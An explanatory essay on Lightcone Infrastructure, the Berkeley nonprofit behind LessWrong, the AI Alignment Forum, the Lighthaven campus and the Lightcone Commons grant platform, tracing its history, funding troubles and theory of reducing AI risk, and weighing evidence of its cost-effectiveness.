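# Lightcone Infrastructure's theory of change: reducing AI risk through forums, venues and grantmaking

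## What Lightcone Infrastructure is and how its priorities changed

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, a public forum for long-form discussion, and the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It also owns Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley that it rents out for conferences and research programmes. Oliver Habryka, who began rebuilding LessWrong in 2017, leads the organisation and writes most of what it publishes about itself, so most of the reasons in this history are the ones he gave.

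Lightcone Infrastructure aims to lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. It describes itself as building "infrastructure for truth-seeking and world-saving", and its staff mostly make things for other people to use. Its theory of change, the account of how its activities lead step by step to the result it wants, therefore depends on what those people do. In an application on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, Habryka described the plan as reducing risk from AI by building infrastructure for people who do good work on it, and by improving the culture and methods of the community he thinks is most likely to make progress. He added that he was not committed to any detailed plan.

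That community has two overlapping parts. The rationalist community is the network of writers, researchers and readers that formed around LessWrong and the study of clear reasoning. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members came to see AI as one of the largest problems. Lightcone draws many of its users, tenants and donors from these two groups.

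### Rebuilding a forum, 2017 to 2020

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, founded LessWrong in 2009. He and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stopped maintaining it around 2012, and by 2016, in Habryka's judgement, the site was basically dead. Habryka blamed outdated software and a lack of moderators. He wrote forum software from scratch, launched it in late 2017 and recruited a team to develop and moderate the site. The team worked inside the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and later moved to a separate charity. Habryka told Manifund readers that most measures of activity had grown three- to ninefold since 2018. The Effective Altruism Forum runs on the same code.

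The AI Alignment Forum followed in 2018 to address a narrower problem. Habryka estimates that a newcomer in 2017 would have needed more than 200 hours to understand alignment research from public material, if that was possible at all. The ideas were shared in conversations among a few researchers around MIRI and Paul Christiano, who was then developing his own approach. The team wanted people to be able to learn the field by reading, and Habryka thinks that by 2020 they could get a working grasp of it in 20 to 30 hours.

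The team next worked on grant software, which drew less public notice than the forums. From 2019 it helped build the S-Process for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker funded mostly by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The "S" stands for "simulation" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The software combines the judgements of several evaluators and funders into one set of grants, and funders have since used it to give away more than $100M.

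### A wider mission and a place to meet, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and expanded its scope well beyond software. Habryka calls the new approach "end-to-end ownership". Staff would take responsibility for the success of the whole community around AI alignment, rationality and effective altruism, and would look for important work that nobody else had taken on.

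Some of that work was policing the community. Habryka and a colleague, Ben Pace, spent over 200 hours investigating the collapse of Leverage Research, an organisation in the same social world, and shared their findings privately with people who were thinking of getting involved with it. Lightcone later published an investigation of another group, Nonlinear, after former staff reported abusive treatment. Running a forum does not require such investigations, which make sense only if Lightcone's aim is the health of the community itself.

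Lightcone's larger commitment was to physical space. In 2021 it opened shared offices for organisations and individuals working on existential risk, with an operations team and an application system. It also used the offices to bring in new people. In December 2021 it invited about 60 students to Berkeley for two weeks to learn about alignment and meet researchers, and it started a machine-learning bootcamp with Redwood Research.

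Mixing the two groups was hard. Established researchers told the staff they felt overwhelmed whenever a programme was running, and some of the students idolised them to a degree Habryka thought unhealthy. He concluded that a single large floor forced too much contact, while several floors of an office block would mostly prevent chance meetings. He wanted separate buildings around a shared courtyard, and he knew of only one such venue in Berkeley, a hotel property. Starting in 2022, Lightcone bought the property and renovated it as Lighthaven. The offices closed in 2023, partly because Habryka and Pace had come to doubt that the community using them was doing good.

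Unlike the forum, Lighthaven could also earn money. It took in about $1.1M in its first nine months. Before the end of its first year, it was covering about 70% of its costs while about 45% full, and Habryka guessed that it would mostly pay for itself within another year or two. LessWrong still needed the largest share of donations. The budget in the Manifund application was $2.7M after rental income, with $1.4M for the forum and related online work, $0.9M for the campus and $0.4M for overhead.

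### The large donors leave

Lightcone had bought a hotel at a moment when money for this kind of work was plentiful, and the money soon became scarce.

Lightcone's largest institutional backer was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In September 2022 it recommended two grants totalling $4.5M over two years for general support, citing both the offices and LessWrong. Its next award, in 2023, was $2.96M over two years. It directed $2.59M of this to LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and labelled the remaining $370,000 an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Open Philanthropy was therefore already ending its support for the community and property work while it still funded the forum.

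Lightcone Infrastructure then lost support for the forum too, when Good Ventures decided to leave this broad area of giving. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money. Lightcone attributes the loss to political and reputational limits on its former funders, and maintains that the staff who evaluated it still think it highly cost-effective. Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had handled several of the grants, partly supports this account. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive, but he also wrote that Good Ventures left before his team had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and that he was unsure what it would have decided. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence about either the quality of Lightcone's work or whether its funding would otherwise have been renewed.

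The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a major funder of work on existential risk until it went bankrupt in November 2022. Lightcone lost a funder and, in the disruption that followed, deferred a $1M interest payment on Lighthaven. It also had to reach a settlement with the FTX estate, which was recovering money for the exchange's creditors. Tallinn and an associated company supplied $1.7M toward that settlement as an advance on future donations. In return, Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF's evaluators recommend for Lightcone until the withheld amount reaches $1.29M.

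That arrangement reduced support from SFF, the one large institution still giving. SFF's support was already limited because it bars evaluators from recommending money to their friends, and Habryka estimates that about half of them have historically had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's case. After the deduction, SFF's pledge to match donations in the latest fundraiser fell from 25% to 12.5%. Private individuals now have to fill most of the gap.

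### Websites for others, and the accounts for 2025

Although donors were in short supply, Lightcone spent much of 2025 on other people's projects instead of concentrating on its own two established ones. Habryka's reason was that the best way he knew to improve the world was to help more of humanity realise that AI will be a big deal, probably soon, and to inform the people who will make the important decisions. A well-designed public website can reach people beyond LessWrong's readers, who come looking for such arguments.

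Lightcone built the site for *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that the AI Futures team, a small research group, published that April. It then made the website and marketing materials for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. In October it put together, in a week, the site for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party in the United States should reform itself. Habryka conceded that this was a weird project for Lightcone, but argued that humanity's future depends uncomfortably on how well the United States is governed. The *Deciding to Win* team asked him to add that they had hired Lightcone for its speed and skill and endorsed none of its other views.

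These jobs did not solve Lightcone's funding problem. The AI Futures team paid around $100,000, which was less than the staff time cost, and only *Deciding to Win* paid a market rate. Habryka presents the jobs as a result of hiring generalists and staying free to change direction, which had also led a team of web developers to own a conference venue.

The accounts for 2025 show what donors were paying for by then.

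| 2025 | Cost | Revenue | Left for donors to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthaven, including that year's $1M mortgage interest | about $3.6M | about $3.2M | about $0.4M |
| LessWrong and all other projects | | | about $1.7M |
| Deferred mortgage interest | $1M | | $1M |
| Total | | | about $3.1M |

Lighthaven came close to the break-even that Habryka had predicted. About $300,000 of its costs was property tax, and Lightcone has applied for an exemption that would bring a refund. The deferred interest was a one-off, but Habryka dates it inconsistently. In the main text of his fundraising post he calls it the payment for 2024, while in a footnote he writes that Lightcone deferred a payment from 2023 to 2024. Donations in 2025 almost exactly matched the $3.1M, leaving no surplus. When Habryka wrote the post near the end of the year, Lightcone had less than a month of spending in the bank.

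Lightcone Infrastructure said it needed about $2M to carry on as before in 2026, and it hoped to raise $3M. With less than $1.4M, Habryka expected to shut the organisation down, start selling Lighthaven and find a safe home for LessWrong's archive. With between $1.4M and $2M, Lightcone would have to borrow against a neighbouring property it also owns. Lighthaven was also losing some business from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that had brought in about $1.2M of its 2025 revenue and was moving its summer programme to its own building.

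By early June 2026, donors had given $1,457,155 through the campaign's donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*. This was well short of the $2M goal and just above the level at which Habryka had expected Lightcone to close. The full sum may be higher, because Lightcone also takes cryptocurrency, stock and some foreign gifts by other routes.

### Into large-scale grantmaking, 2026

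Lightcone had run its own grant round once before, in 2023, when Lightspeed Grants gave out about $8M. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* said the application form should take no more than one to two hours. The work then stalled for lack of money. Habryka did not feel comfortable applying to a fund that his own team ran, and Lightcone's funders, apart from SFF, had been less keen on grant software than on its other projects.

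The prospect of an enormous new supply of donors brought it back. Many early employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have pledged shares to charity under a scheme in which the company adds three for every one they give. In late 2025 Habryka thought there was about a 35% chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026, and he expected a major share buy-back that year even if it did not. He thought that if it went public at a valuation of around $300 billion, its employees might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. Habryka admitted that Lightcone's fairly adversarial stance toward the AI companies made it an odd choice to handle their employees' money, but he saw nobody else he expected to do it well.

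In 2025 Lightcone took in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small fund for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. In July 2026 it launched Lightcone Commons, a platform based on the S-Process, where funders can follow the rankings of evaluators they trust and split the cost of projects that several of them want to support. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected participants to distribute between $15M and $25M in the first round and hoped for similar amounts every three months after that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in that round, gave a figure of about $20M in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi). By mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were settled, and another fund had begun to take applications through the platform (Lightcone Commons, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*). Manifund and Lightcone's startup incubator, *Surplus*, offered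 founders $100,000 each and six weeks at Lighthaven in summer 2026.

Habryka named Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz as the two biggest funders for the first round. Moskovitz's foundation had stopped paying for Lightcone's own work. His grants on the platform go to other organisations, but Lightcone charges funders a 3% fee on top of what they give. With four rounds a year of $15M to $25M each, the fees come to between $1.8M and $3M a year, before discounts for large funders and the cost of running the platform. Lightcone had asked its donors for about $2M to get through 2026.

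## Lightcone's case: how better discussion and support are meant to reduce AI risk

A forum, a converted hotel and a grantmaking platform look like unrelated businesses. Habryka defends all of them with one argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Few people are working seriously on how humanity can get through the arrival of very powerful AI.
2. What those people achieve depends on how well they reason, whom they meet and whether anyone pays them.
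3. Shared infrastructure can improve all of this at once, for many people.
4. If they do better work, the people who make the big decisions about AI will decide better.

Some steps have much more support than others. Habryka states the first as fact and mostly takes the second for granted. Good colleagues and a salary help, but the argument requires that a lack of them is what holds the work back. A better forum will not do much if the real obstacle is that the technical problem is too hard, or that AI companies have commercial reasons to ignore the answers.

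Most of Habryka's argument concerns the third step. For the fourth, he mainly offers evidence that the ideas have spread. He thinks that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He also cites Matt Clifford, a British technology investor and government adviser, who visited Beijing before an international AI summit and found researchers there categorizing the risks much as a LessWrong post would. Clifford added that he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal. Even if all of it was, influencing a decision does not necessarily improve it. Habryka largely assumes that the influence is good, though he concedes that it is exceptionally hard to know whether one is pushing the long-run future in a good direction.

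### Putting the field in writing

If Habryka is right that public posts cut the time needed to learn alignment research from over 200 hours to 20 or 30, they save at least 170,000 hours for every thousand people who learn the field, or about 85 years of full-time work. The larger gain may be in people who would otherwise never have started, since before these posts a student far from Berkeley who knew nobody at MIRI had almost no way to enter the field.

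Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed in 2020. He judged that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10, which is still low. Both men were close to the project, and people in a growing field would have written some of this material anyway.

Only approved members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. This gives specialists a forum where their peers set the standard, while outsiders can still read the work and object to it.

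Public writing only helps if readers can find the good parts. On LessWrong, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting karma score affects how prominently a piece appears. Votes from users who have earned a lot of karma count for more than votes from newcomers. Comments also have a separate agreement vote, so a reader can reward a well-argued comment while marking it as wrong. Once a year, users review the previous year's posts and vote on which ones held up, which gives authors some reason to write things that will still look sensible later.

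Moderators check newcomers' first contributions and decide what belongs on the front page. They usually keep organisational announcements off it, including Habryka's own launch post, *Lightcone Commons*. Their job got much harder in 2025, when the volume of new posts more than tripled and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text.

These rules give more weight to the judgement of established users, which helps if their judgement is good but entrenches their mistakes if it is not. As evidence that it is good, Habryka cites a list of subjects LessWrong took up before most people did, including deep learning, the Covid pandemic and the failure of many psychology experiments to replicate. He admits that this is an imperfect proxy for whether the site makes anyone saner. The list was also drawn up by a supporter and does not count the site's failures.

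### Putting people in the same place

Lightcone spent years moving the field out of private conversation, so buying Lighthaven, a campus designed to produce more of it, seems to work against that effort. The two are compatible if conversation and writing are good for different things. People will try out a half-formed idea on one listener that they would never post, and they learn in person whom they want to work with. Writing then shares the results with everyone who wasn't there. The danger in 2017 was that conversation was the only way for ideas to spread.

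Lightcone combined the two most directly in November 2025 with Inkhaven, a month-long writing residency at Lighthaven. Its 41 writers had to publish a post every day or leave, and established bloggers were available to advise them. Inkhaven produced 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, or 28%. Those posts averaged 50 karma, against a comparison figure of 27.8 for the site. At one post a day, 41 people would write about 1,230 posts in a month, so roughly five out of six were published elsewhere.

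Inkhaven shows that a venue can supply a forum with many posts its readers like. It is weaker evidence that the venue improved the writing, because Lightcone chose the residents, some would have published on LessWrong that month anyway, and readers who knew about the residency may have voted generously. Karma also measures what LessWrong users enjoy, which may have little to do with AI risk when the posts come from a month of daily blogging.

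### A small team that does whatever is missing

Lightcone runs a forum, a hotel and a grant round with the same people, which few organisations would do. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an earlier appeal for donations, Habryka called Lightcone the primary infrastructure provider for the rationality and AI safety communities, while admitting that "infrastructure" is a big fuzzy word. This breadth follows from the "end-to-end ownership" that Lightcone adopted in 2021. A specialist organisation can do its own job perfectly, but the whole effort can still fail because no one was responsible for something it needed.

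That ambition requires staff who can learn new kinds of work. In late 2025 Habryka published, as Lightcone Principles, some of the short memos he writes to remind his team how to operate. One, "Question the requirements", tells staff to ask whether a constraint is real before they work around it. Another, "Do not hand off what you cannot pick up", advises against delegating a task you could not do yourself, because you will be unable to tell whether the other person is doing it well. Someone who follows that rule has to learn a good deal about building work before hiring a builder. The rule keeps quality under the team's control, but it also keeps the team small, since the organisation can take on only as much as its own people have time to learn.

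Each new project takes staff away from an old one. Rebuilding LessWrong's underlying code in 2025 took about eight months of staff time. Lightspeed Grants, the round Lightcone ran in 2023, took about the same, according to a reply in the forum thread *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*. The round also paid five evaluators honorariums of $20,000 each. The reply added that the work did not seem to pay well, and that giving away millions of dollars was a bad combination with being sued by FTX.

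Lightcone Commons charges a 3% platform fee and a 2% evaluator fee. On the roughly $8M that Lightspeed gave out, these would have brought Lightcone $240,000 and the five evaluators a total of $160,000, instead of the $100,000 total the evaluators actually received.

### From opinions to grants

Donors have a coordination problem that investors lack. An investor wants to get into a good company early, when shares are cheap. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that a donor would rather be last, because if someone else pays for the project first, the donor can spend the money on something only they care about. Good projects can then go underfunded while several willing donors wait for each other.

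The S-Process addresses this by having everyone state in advance how much they value each possible grant. An evaluator draws a value curve for each project they assess. The curve shows the marginal value of funding, which is how much good the next dollar would do given the money the project already has. It normally slopes down, because the first $100,000 may pay a founder's salary while the fifth $100,000 may pay for a nicer office.

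Suppose an evaluator thinks the first dollar to project A does 10 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000. For project B, the value starts at 6 units and reaches zero at $600,000. The evaluator has $350,000 to allocate. The software gives the first $200,000 to A, at which point the next dollar to A is worth 6 units, the same as the first dollar to B. It then divides the remaining $150,000 so that the next dollar stays equally valuable in both projects, which brings A to $250,000 and B to $100,000. The next dollar to either would be worth 5 units, so by the evaluator's estimates, moving money between them would not do more good.

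Lightcone Commons collects the same information as a "funding order", a ranking of where money should go first and when it should start going elsewhere too. Evaluators rank projects. Funders can rank either projects or evaluators. If they rank evaluators, their money follows one evaluator's list until the next recommendation on it looks no better than another evaluator's. Habryka suggests that funders who don't know any of the evaluators spend about 10 hours reading their work, and that funders who want to choose projects directly set aside about 50 hours.

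When two funders want the same grant, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. If one funder is giving $6M, another is giving $2M, and both back a $400,000 grant, the first pays $300,000 and the second pays $100,000. If the smaller funder thought the project deserved only $200,000, they would split that amount as $150,000 and $50,000, and the larger funder would also pay the remaining $200,000, for a total of $350,000. Fees on the full $400,000 would add $12,000 for Lightcone and $8,000 for the evaluators who recommended the grant.

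The smaller funder could cheat by hiding their interest, in which case the larger one might pay the whole $400,000 and leave the smaller one $100,000 better off. Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that people can game the system to some extent, but he thinks they can't do it without being obvious. Every other funder and evaluator can see funding orders by default, and a round closes only when all the funders have approved their final allocations. Anyone who then fails to pay within two months is barred from future rounds. The protection is mostly social, and it should work best while the funders are few and know one another.

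### What changed from the older process

Mowshowitz has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times and remains positive about it, but he thought its 2026 round was breaking down. After an initial filter, evaluators had more than 200 applications to review in an official allotment of 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He consistently spent more than the official hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt short of time.

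Lightcone Commons drops the rule that every evaluator must at least skim every application, and it also drops special tracks. The previous year's round divided twelve evaluators among three tracks, "Main", "Fairness" and "Freedom", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Evaluators on the new platform can stick to the subjects they know. The weakness is that no evaluator may choose to read an unusual project, even though Lightcone hopes to fund such projects through the platform. Lightcone's staff do look at every application first, though, and rate it from one to five stars.

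Another complaint was about speed. A commenter on the launch post calculated that a quarterly round with a two-month review could leave applicants waiting two to five months. Habryka replied that the wait would average about two months after the first round, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. For urgent cases, funders can also give trusted people a budget to spend without waiting for a round. If such a person gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards that project money, the first $10,000 of the award refills their budget. They can therefore act quickly on grants they expect others to endorse, but their budget isn't refilled if they guess wrong.

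This resembles regranting, which FTX's charitable fund used in 2022 when it gave many individuals money to pass on as they saw fit. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, wrote in November that the community might be back in a similar freewheeling period, and asked what Lightcone Commons could do to make it go better. In the replies he wished for some way to report bad conduct across the field, though he could not see how to build one without a chilling effect. On the platform, neither funders nor evaluators can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Habryka intends this, because he wants people who disagree strongly to be able to use the same system. This protects good ideas that are unpopular, but it also means that one enthusiastic funder can pay for a project that everyone else on the platform considers harmful.

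### Round one, and who watches Lightcone

Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first round added up to about $24M, near the top of the range he expected. Jaan Tallinn offered $10M on condition that others contributed another $10M. The list also included about $5M from Dustin Moskovitz, at least $5M in total from two anonymous donors, about $2M each from the Long Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and some $300,000 from two individuals. Without Moskovitz, the other contributions would have totaled roughly $9.3M, slightly less than the $10M needed to meet Tallinn's condition. Funders could still withdraw their pledges when Habryka published the list. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on the round.

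Lightcone has several interests in where the money goes. It collects 3% of everything, so it gains from a larger round whether or not the grants are good. Habryka is an evaluator and selects the others, except those that funders bring themselves. Caleb Parikh, another evaluator, runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which is now part of Lightcone, and heads the Long Term Future Fund. Both funds are spending on the platform where he evaluates grants. Lightcone is also a charity that constantly needs donations from largely the same funders.

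The launch post contains no rule for handling Lightcone's own conflicts of interest, such as a recommendation to fund Lightcone. Its general safeguards are that funders keep control of their money, can read almost all the evaluations before committing anything, and can ignore any evaluator they distrust. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is stricter and requires evaluators with a conflict of interest to recuse themselves. A funder with 50 hours to spare may not need such a rule, but Lightcone Commons is aimed at people with far less time, who would benefit from one.

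A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked why anyone should trust a funding coordinator that seems perennially close to bankruptcy. Lightcone can fairly answer that its former backers left for reasons other than the quality of its grant software. The worry about continuity is harder to dismiss, because other charities will come to depend on a quarterly funding round run by an organisation that expected to close if its own fundraiser fell short.

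### The money from AI companies

Habryka built the platform before most of its intended donors had arrived. He had given Anthropic about a 35% chance of going public in 2026, and it did so on 19 November. The Associated Press reported in "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" that the first day of trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. One event is little evidence of whether 35% was a sensible estimate. The size of the listing matters more, because the valuation was nearly six times the one on which Habryka had based his guess that employees would give more than $5 billion a year.

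Some months before the listing, Nan Ransohoff made an even larger rough estimate, that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together intended to give an extra $37 billion a year. Kling (2026), in *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, quoted the figure with dismay. He would rather the rich kept their money and invested it in profit-seeking businesses than gave more influence to the people who direct philanthropy.

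Lightcone's strategy depends on the opposite view, that this money could do a great deal of good but will probably be wasted without help. Mowshowitz expects the new donors to be very busy and expert in other fields. He thinks that, left alone, they will pick safe and famous charities, defer to cautious institutions or to someone with their own agenda, and often give nothing for years. Small and strange projects, which he and Habryka think donors most often miss, would lose out. The donors also have a personal reason to delegate. Once people know that a donor is giving away a fortune, the donor can no longer be sure why anyone is friendly or agrees with them. Mowshowitz worries that the same could happen to evaluators like himself, though he has not seen it in his work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

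If Habryka is right, even a small improvement in how these donors choose would outweigh anything Lightcone could do with its own budget of a few million dollars. But the platform is still very small compared with the sums it was built for. Four rounds a year at the size he expected would move $60M to $100M, less than 0.3% of Ransohoff's $37 billion.

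## Whether the work achieves enough for its cost

Donors covered about $3.1M of Lightcone's spending in 2025. They could have given that money to alignment researchers or people lobbying for AI laws instead, so Lightcone's work has to be compared with what those alternatives would have achieved. Habryka has made many numerical estimates of whether the work is worth its cost. In *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, he calls them "terrible quantitative estimates" and warns that they leave out 95% of the complexity, but a few are better than that description suggests.

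### Does LessWrong improve anyone's reasoning?

Habryka's main evidence is his list of subjects that LessWrong users took up early, which also includes prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He has also listed what he considers the site's worst predictions. Users thought neural networks were unpromising, believed they could ignore politics, and expected Covid to spread much more uncontrollably than it did. They also wanted to solve alignment rather than delay superhuman AI for a long while, which he now considers a mistake.

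The two lists overlap. Early interest in deep learning is one of the hits, but neural networks, which deep learning uses, are among the misses. Covid is on both lists. A subject can be on both because people can pay attention to it early, which counts as a hit, and still hold wrong beliefs about it, which count as a miss. A forum with thousands of members will have early enthusiasts and early sceptics on almost any subject, and someone drawing up a list years later can choose which to include.

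A fairer test would compare LessWrong users with readers of another technical forum, to see whether those readers spotted the same things just as early. It would also count the subjects LessWrong users took up that went nowhere. Habryka offers no such count. Even a good result wouldn't show whether the site teaches people to reason well or attracts people who already do.

He once ran something closer to a test. For a year or two he kept a simulated investment portfolio and acted on any LessWrong comment that gave investment advice and scored over 40 karma. It returned 80% in the first year, but half of that came from a bet against one company, Nikola. He then put half the portfolio into options, forgot about them until they had expired, and lost most of the simulated money. He admits the loss was his own fault, but one good year that depended so much on one tip is still very little evidence.

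Some users worry more about how the community responds to evidence against its views. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, an open feedback thread, one user complained that many people would not count GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, as even a positive sign. To this user, the model seemed fairly well aligned with what OpenAI wanted, in ways that Yudkowsky and others had said would be very hard. The usual defence is that methods that work on today's systems may fail on much more intelligent ones. That may be right, but people who believe it should be able to name in advance a result that would change their minds.

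### Groupthink, and the blogs that might have existed

One critic, whom Habryka quotes at length, thinks a larger LessWrong could be bad for the world. The critic objects first to weighted voting and to the rule that lets authors moderate comments on their own posts. The critic thinks both encourage groupthink, and that removing them would be worth losing some posts by nervous writers.

Some support for this comes from people who like the site. One reader who was delighted with Inkhaven said that before it, the front page had started to feel "corporate", with writers catering to the lowest common denominator of LessWrong taste. An older discussion of the voting system offered a possible explanation, which is that many people upvote only what they agree with, giving arguments for popular conclusions an advantage. The separate agreement vote should help. Habryka says it is hard to tell how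 much the team's efforts have achieved.

The complaint about authors moderating comments is weaker, because bloggers can delete comments too. Blogs do differ in having no shared vote that determines which of them everyone reads.

The critic also objects that LessWrong draws writing away from other sites. If its writers would otherwise have kept up their own blogs, where the critic thinks they would have had more influence, then Lightcone's growth figures include posts that would have been published anyway. Habryka replies that most of the good alignment research on LessWrong was written only for LessWrong, and that the vast majority of it would otherwise have gone unpublished. His example is *What Failure Looks Like*, one of Paul Christiano's most influential essays, which Christiano published only on the Alignment Forum despite having his own alignment blog. This is an odd example, because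 Christiano could have published the essay on that blog.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote in 2021 that LessWrong had made him more comfortable polishing and posting dialogues, some of which had been private. In 2018 Alex Zhu, an independent researcher, wrote a guide to Christiano's research plans, and Yudkowsky replied to it publicly. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, says the guide was a major reason he came to work on those plans. Zhu might have understood Christiano just as well without a forum, but fewer people would have learned from him. Most of LessWrong's traffic also goes to posts more than a year old, which would be easy to lose if they were scattered across separate blogs.

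The reply is fairly convincing for technical work with a small audience. The critic has a stronger case on general essays, because Inkhaven's residents published about five of every six posts elsewhere.

### What the surveys found

The best outside evidence comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, Lightcone's former funder. Open Philanthropy invited people it thought were doing the most promising work on AI safety and other catastrophic risks, and asked what had helped them get involved or do better work. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023.

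For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how much good it expected from each respondent's work, then calculated how much each organisation had spent per point of impact. LessWrong had spent $46, compared with $88 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and $273 for the Center for Applied Rationality, then LessWrong's parent. Only SPARC spent less per point, at $9, but volunteers mostly run it and the calculation ignores the value of their time. The list of organisations was also incomplete, partly because Open Philanthropy used those whose budgets were easy to get.

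In 2023 it shared how often people named something among their four most important influences, but no cost figures. LessWrong, excluding Yudkowsky's writing, got about 40 mentions, Lightcone's other work got about 15, and 80,000 Hours got 125. Habryka divided these counts by rough budgets for 2020 to early 2023. If that period lasted three and a quarter years, his results for 80,000 Hours and the EA Global conferences follow from his budgets, but his other two figures are too low.

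| | Mentions | Budget per year | Mentions per $1M, as printed | Mentions per $1M, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3M | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6M | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5M | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| EA Global conferences | 70 | $6M | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Habryka therefore undersold Lightcone slightly, though its lead depends on uncertain figures. If Lightcone spent $2.64M a year instead of $2.3M, it would only tie with 80,000 Hours. The 55 mentions may also count up to 15 people twice, because they named both LessWrong and Lightcone's other work. If all 15 were counted twice, only 40 people mentioned Lightcone, or 5.4 per million dollars. But Habryka also left out 45 mentions of Yudkowsky's writing, much of which is on LessWrong. He seems right to conclude that Lightcone is competitive with the best options, and that the case for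 it being the very best is "kind of unstable".

Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who published the 2020 survey as a series of posts, accepts the general method and thinks the samples were large enough, but is more worried about harm. The surveys included questions about it, but they went to people doing well in the field, who are likely to have benefited from its institutions. Someone LessWrong had put off AI safety altogether would probably never have received an invitation. Rose also points out that a reader can believe important discussions happen on LessWrong and still think they would go better on another platform. A mention in a survey doesn't show what the person would have done without the site, so it can't establish Lightcone's counterfactual impact.

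Habryka's other estimates of the forum's value are much weaker. LessWrong gets about 20 million page views a year. Adverts at $2 per thousand views would earn $40,000, while buying the same visits at $2 a click would cost $40M. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither depends on whether the posts helped anyone.

His largest figure is for the S-Process. He is confident that it made the $100M or more given through it at least 20% to 30% more effective, and his best guess is that it doubled the money's effect. Even the lower estimate would be worth $20M to $30M, or between six and ten years of donations to Lightcone at the 2025 level. The only support he gives is a footnote joking that he has a proof too long to fit in the margin.

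### What Lighthaven is worth to the people who rent it

Lighthaven's clients pay, which gives more evidence of what it is worth to them. Lightcone asked organisations it already knew what was the most they would pay before choosing their next-best option. It then set the price halfway between that amount and its estimate of the extra cost of hosting them.

Habryka estimates the value Lighthaven provides by multiplying all of its revenue by 1.33. The multiplier is based on organisers valuing their events, on average, at about twice the extra cost to Lightcone of hosting them. For example, if a workshop costs Lightcone an extra $10,000 and is worth $20,000 to its organiser, the price is $15,000, halfway between the two, and the organiser gets 1.33 times what they paid. The $3.1M in revenue he projected for 2025 becomes about $4.12M of value, against costs of about $3.6M. He argues that anyone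 who would fund the organisations that meet at Lighthaven should therefore be willing to fund the campus.

On another reading of these numbers, clients got about $1M more in value than they paid, while donors covered a gap of about $0.5M. Each donated dollar bought roughly two dollars of benefit for clients, which is a good return if the assumptions hold.

Organisers had a reason to understate their maximum, since each dollar they took off it lowered the price by 50 cents. In the example above, claiming a maximum of $16,000 would cut the bill from $15,000 to $13,000. Understating would make Habryka's estimate too low, and he reports that many organisers raised their valuations after the event. The later figures deserve a little less trust, because organisers then had nothing to lose by being generous.

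Applying the ratio to every client is riskier. MATS, which supplied about $1.2M of the revenue, paid less per day than almost any other client and was already moving part of its programme elsewhere. If Lighthaven was worth no more to MATS than MATS paid, the total value falls to about $3.7M, barely above the $3.6M in costs. If the ratio is instead somewhat too high for all clients, the campus still covers its costs as long as events are worth at least about 1.4 times their extra cost, rather than twice.

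The calculation also treats all clients as equally worth helping. Lighthaven hosts a prediction-market festival and a conference for bloggers, and a donor who cares only about AI risk may want to leave those events out. The $3.6M includes mortgage interest but no return on the rest of the money tied up in the property, which Lightcone bought for $16.5M and renovated for about $6M.

The calculation doesn't include Habryka's main hopes for Lighthaven. He guesses that about ten of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area in the past year took place during Lighthaven events. Nobody could check that guess, but if one of those ten conversations changed how someone at an AI company thought about safety, it might matter more than all the rent.

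### What the next dollar buys

All of these figures are averages over money Lightcone has already spent. LessWrong could have achieved a lot for its cost so far and still be a poor use of another $100,000.

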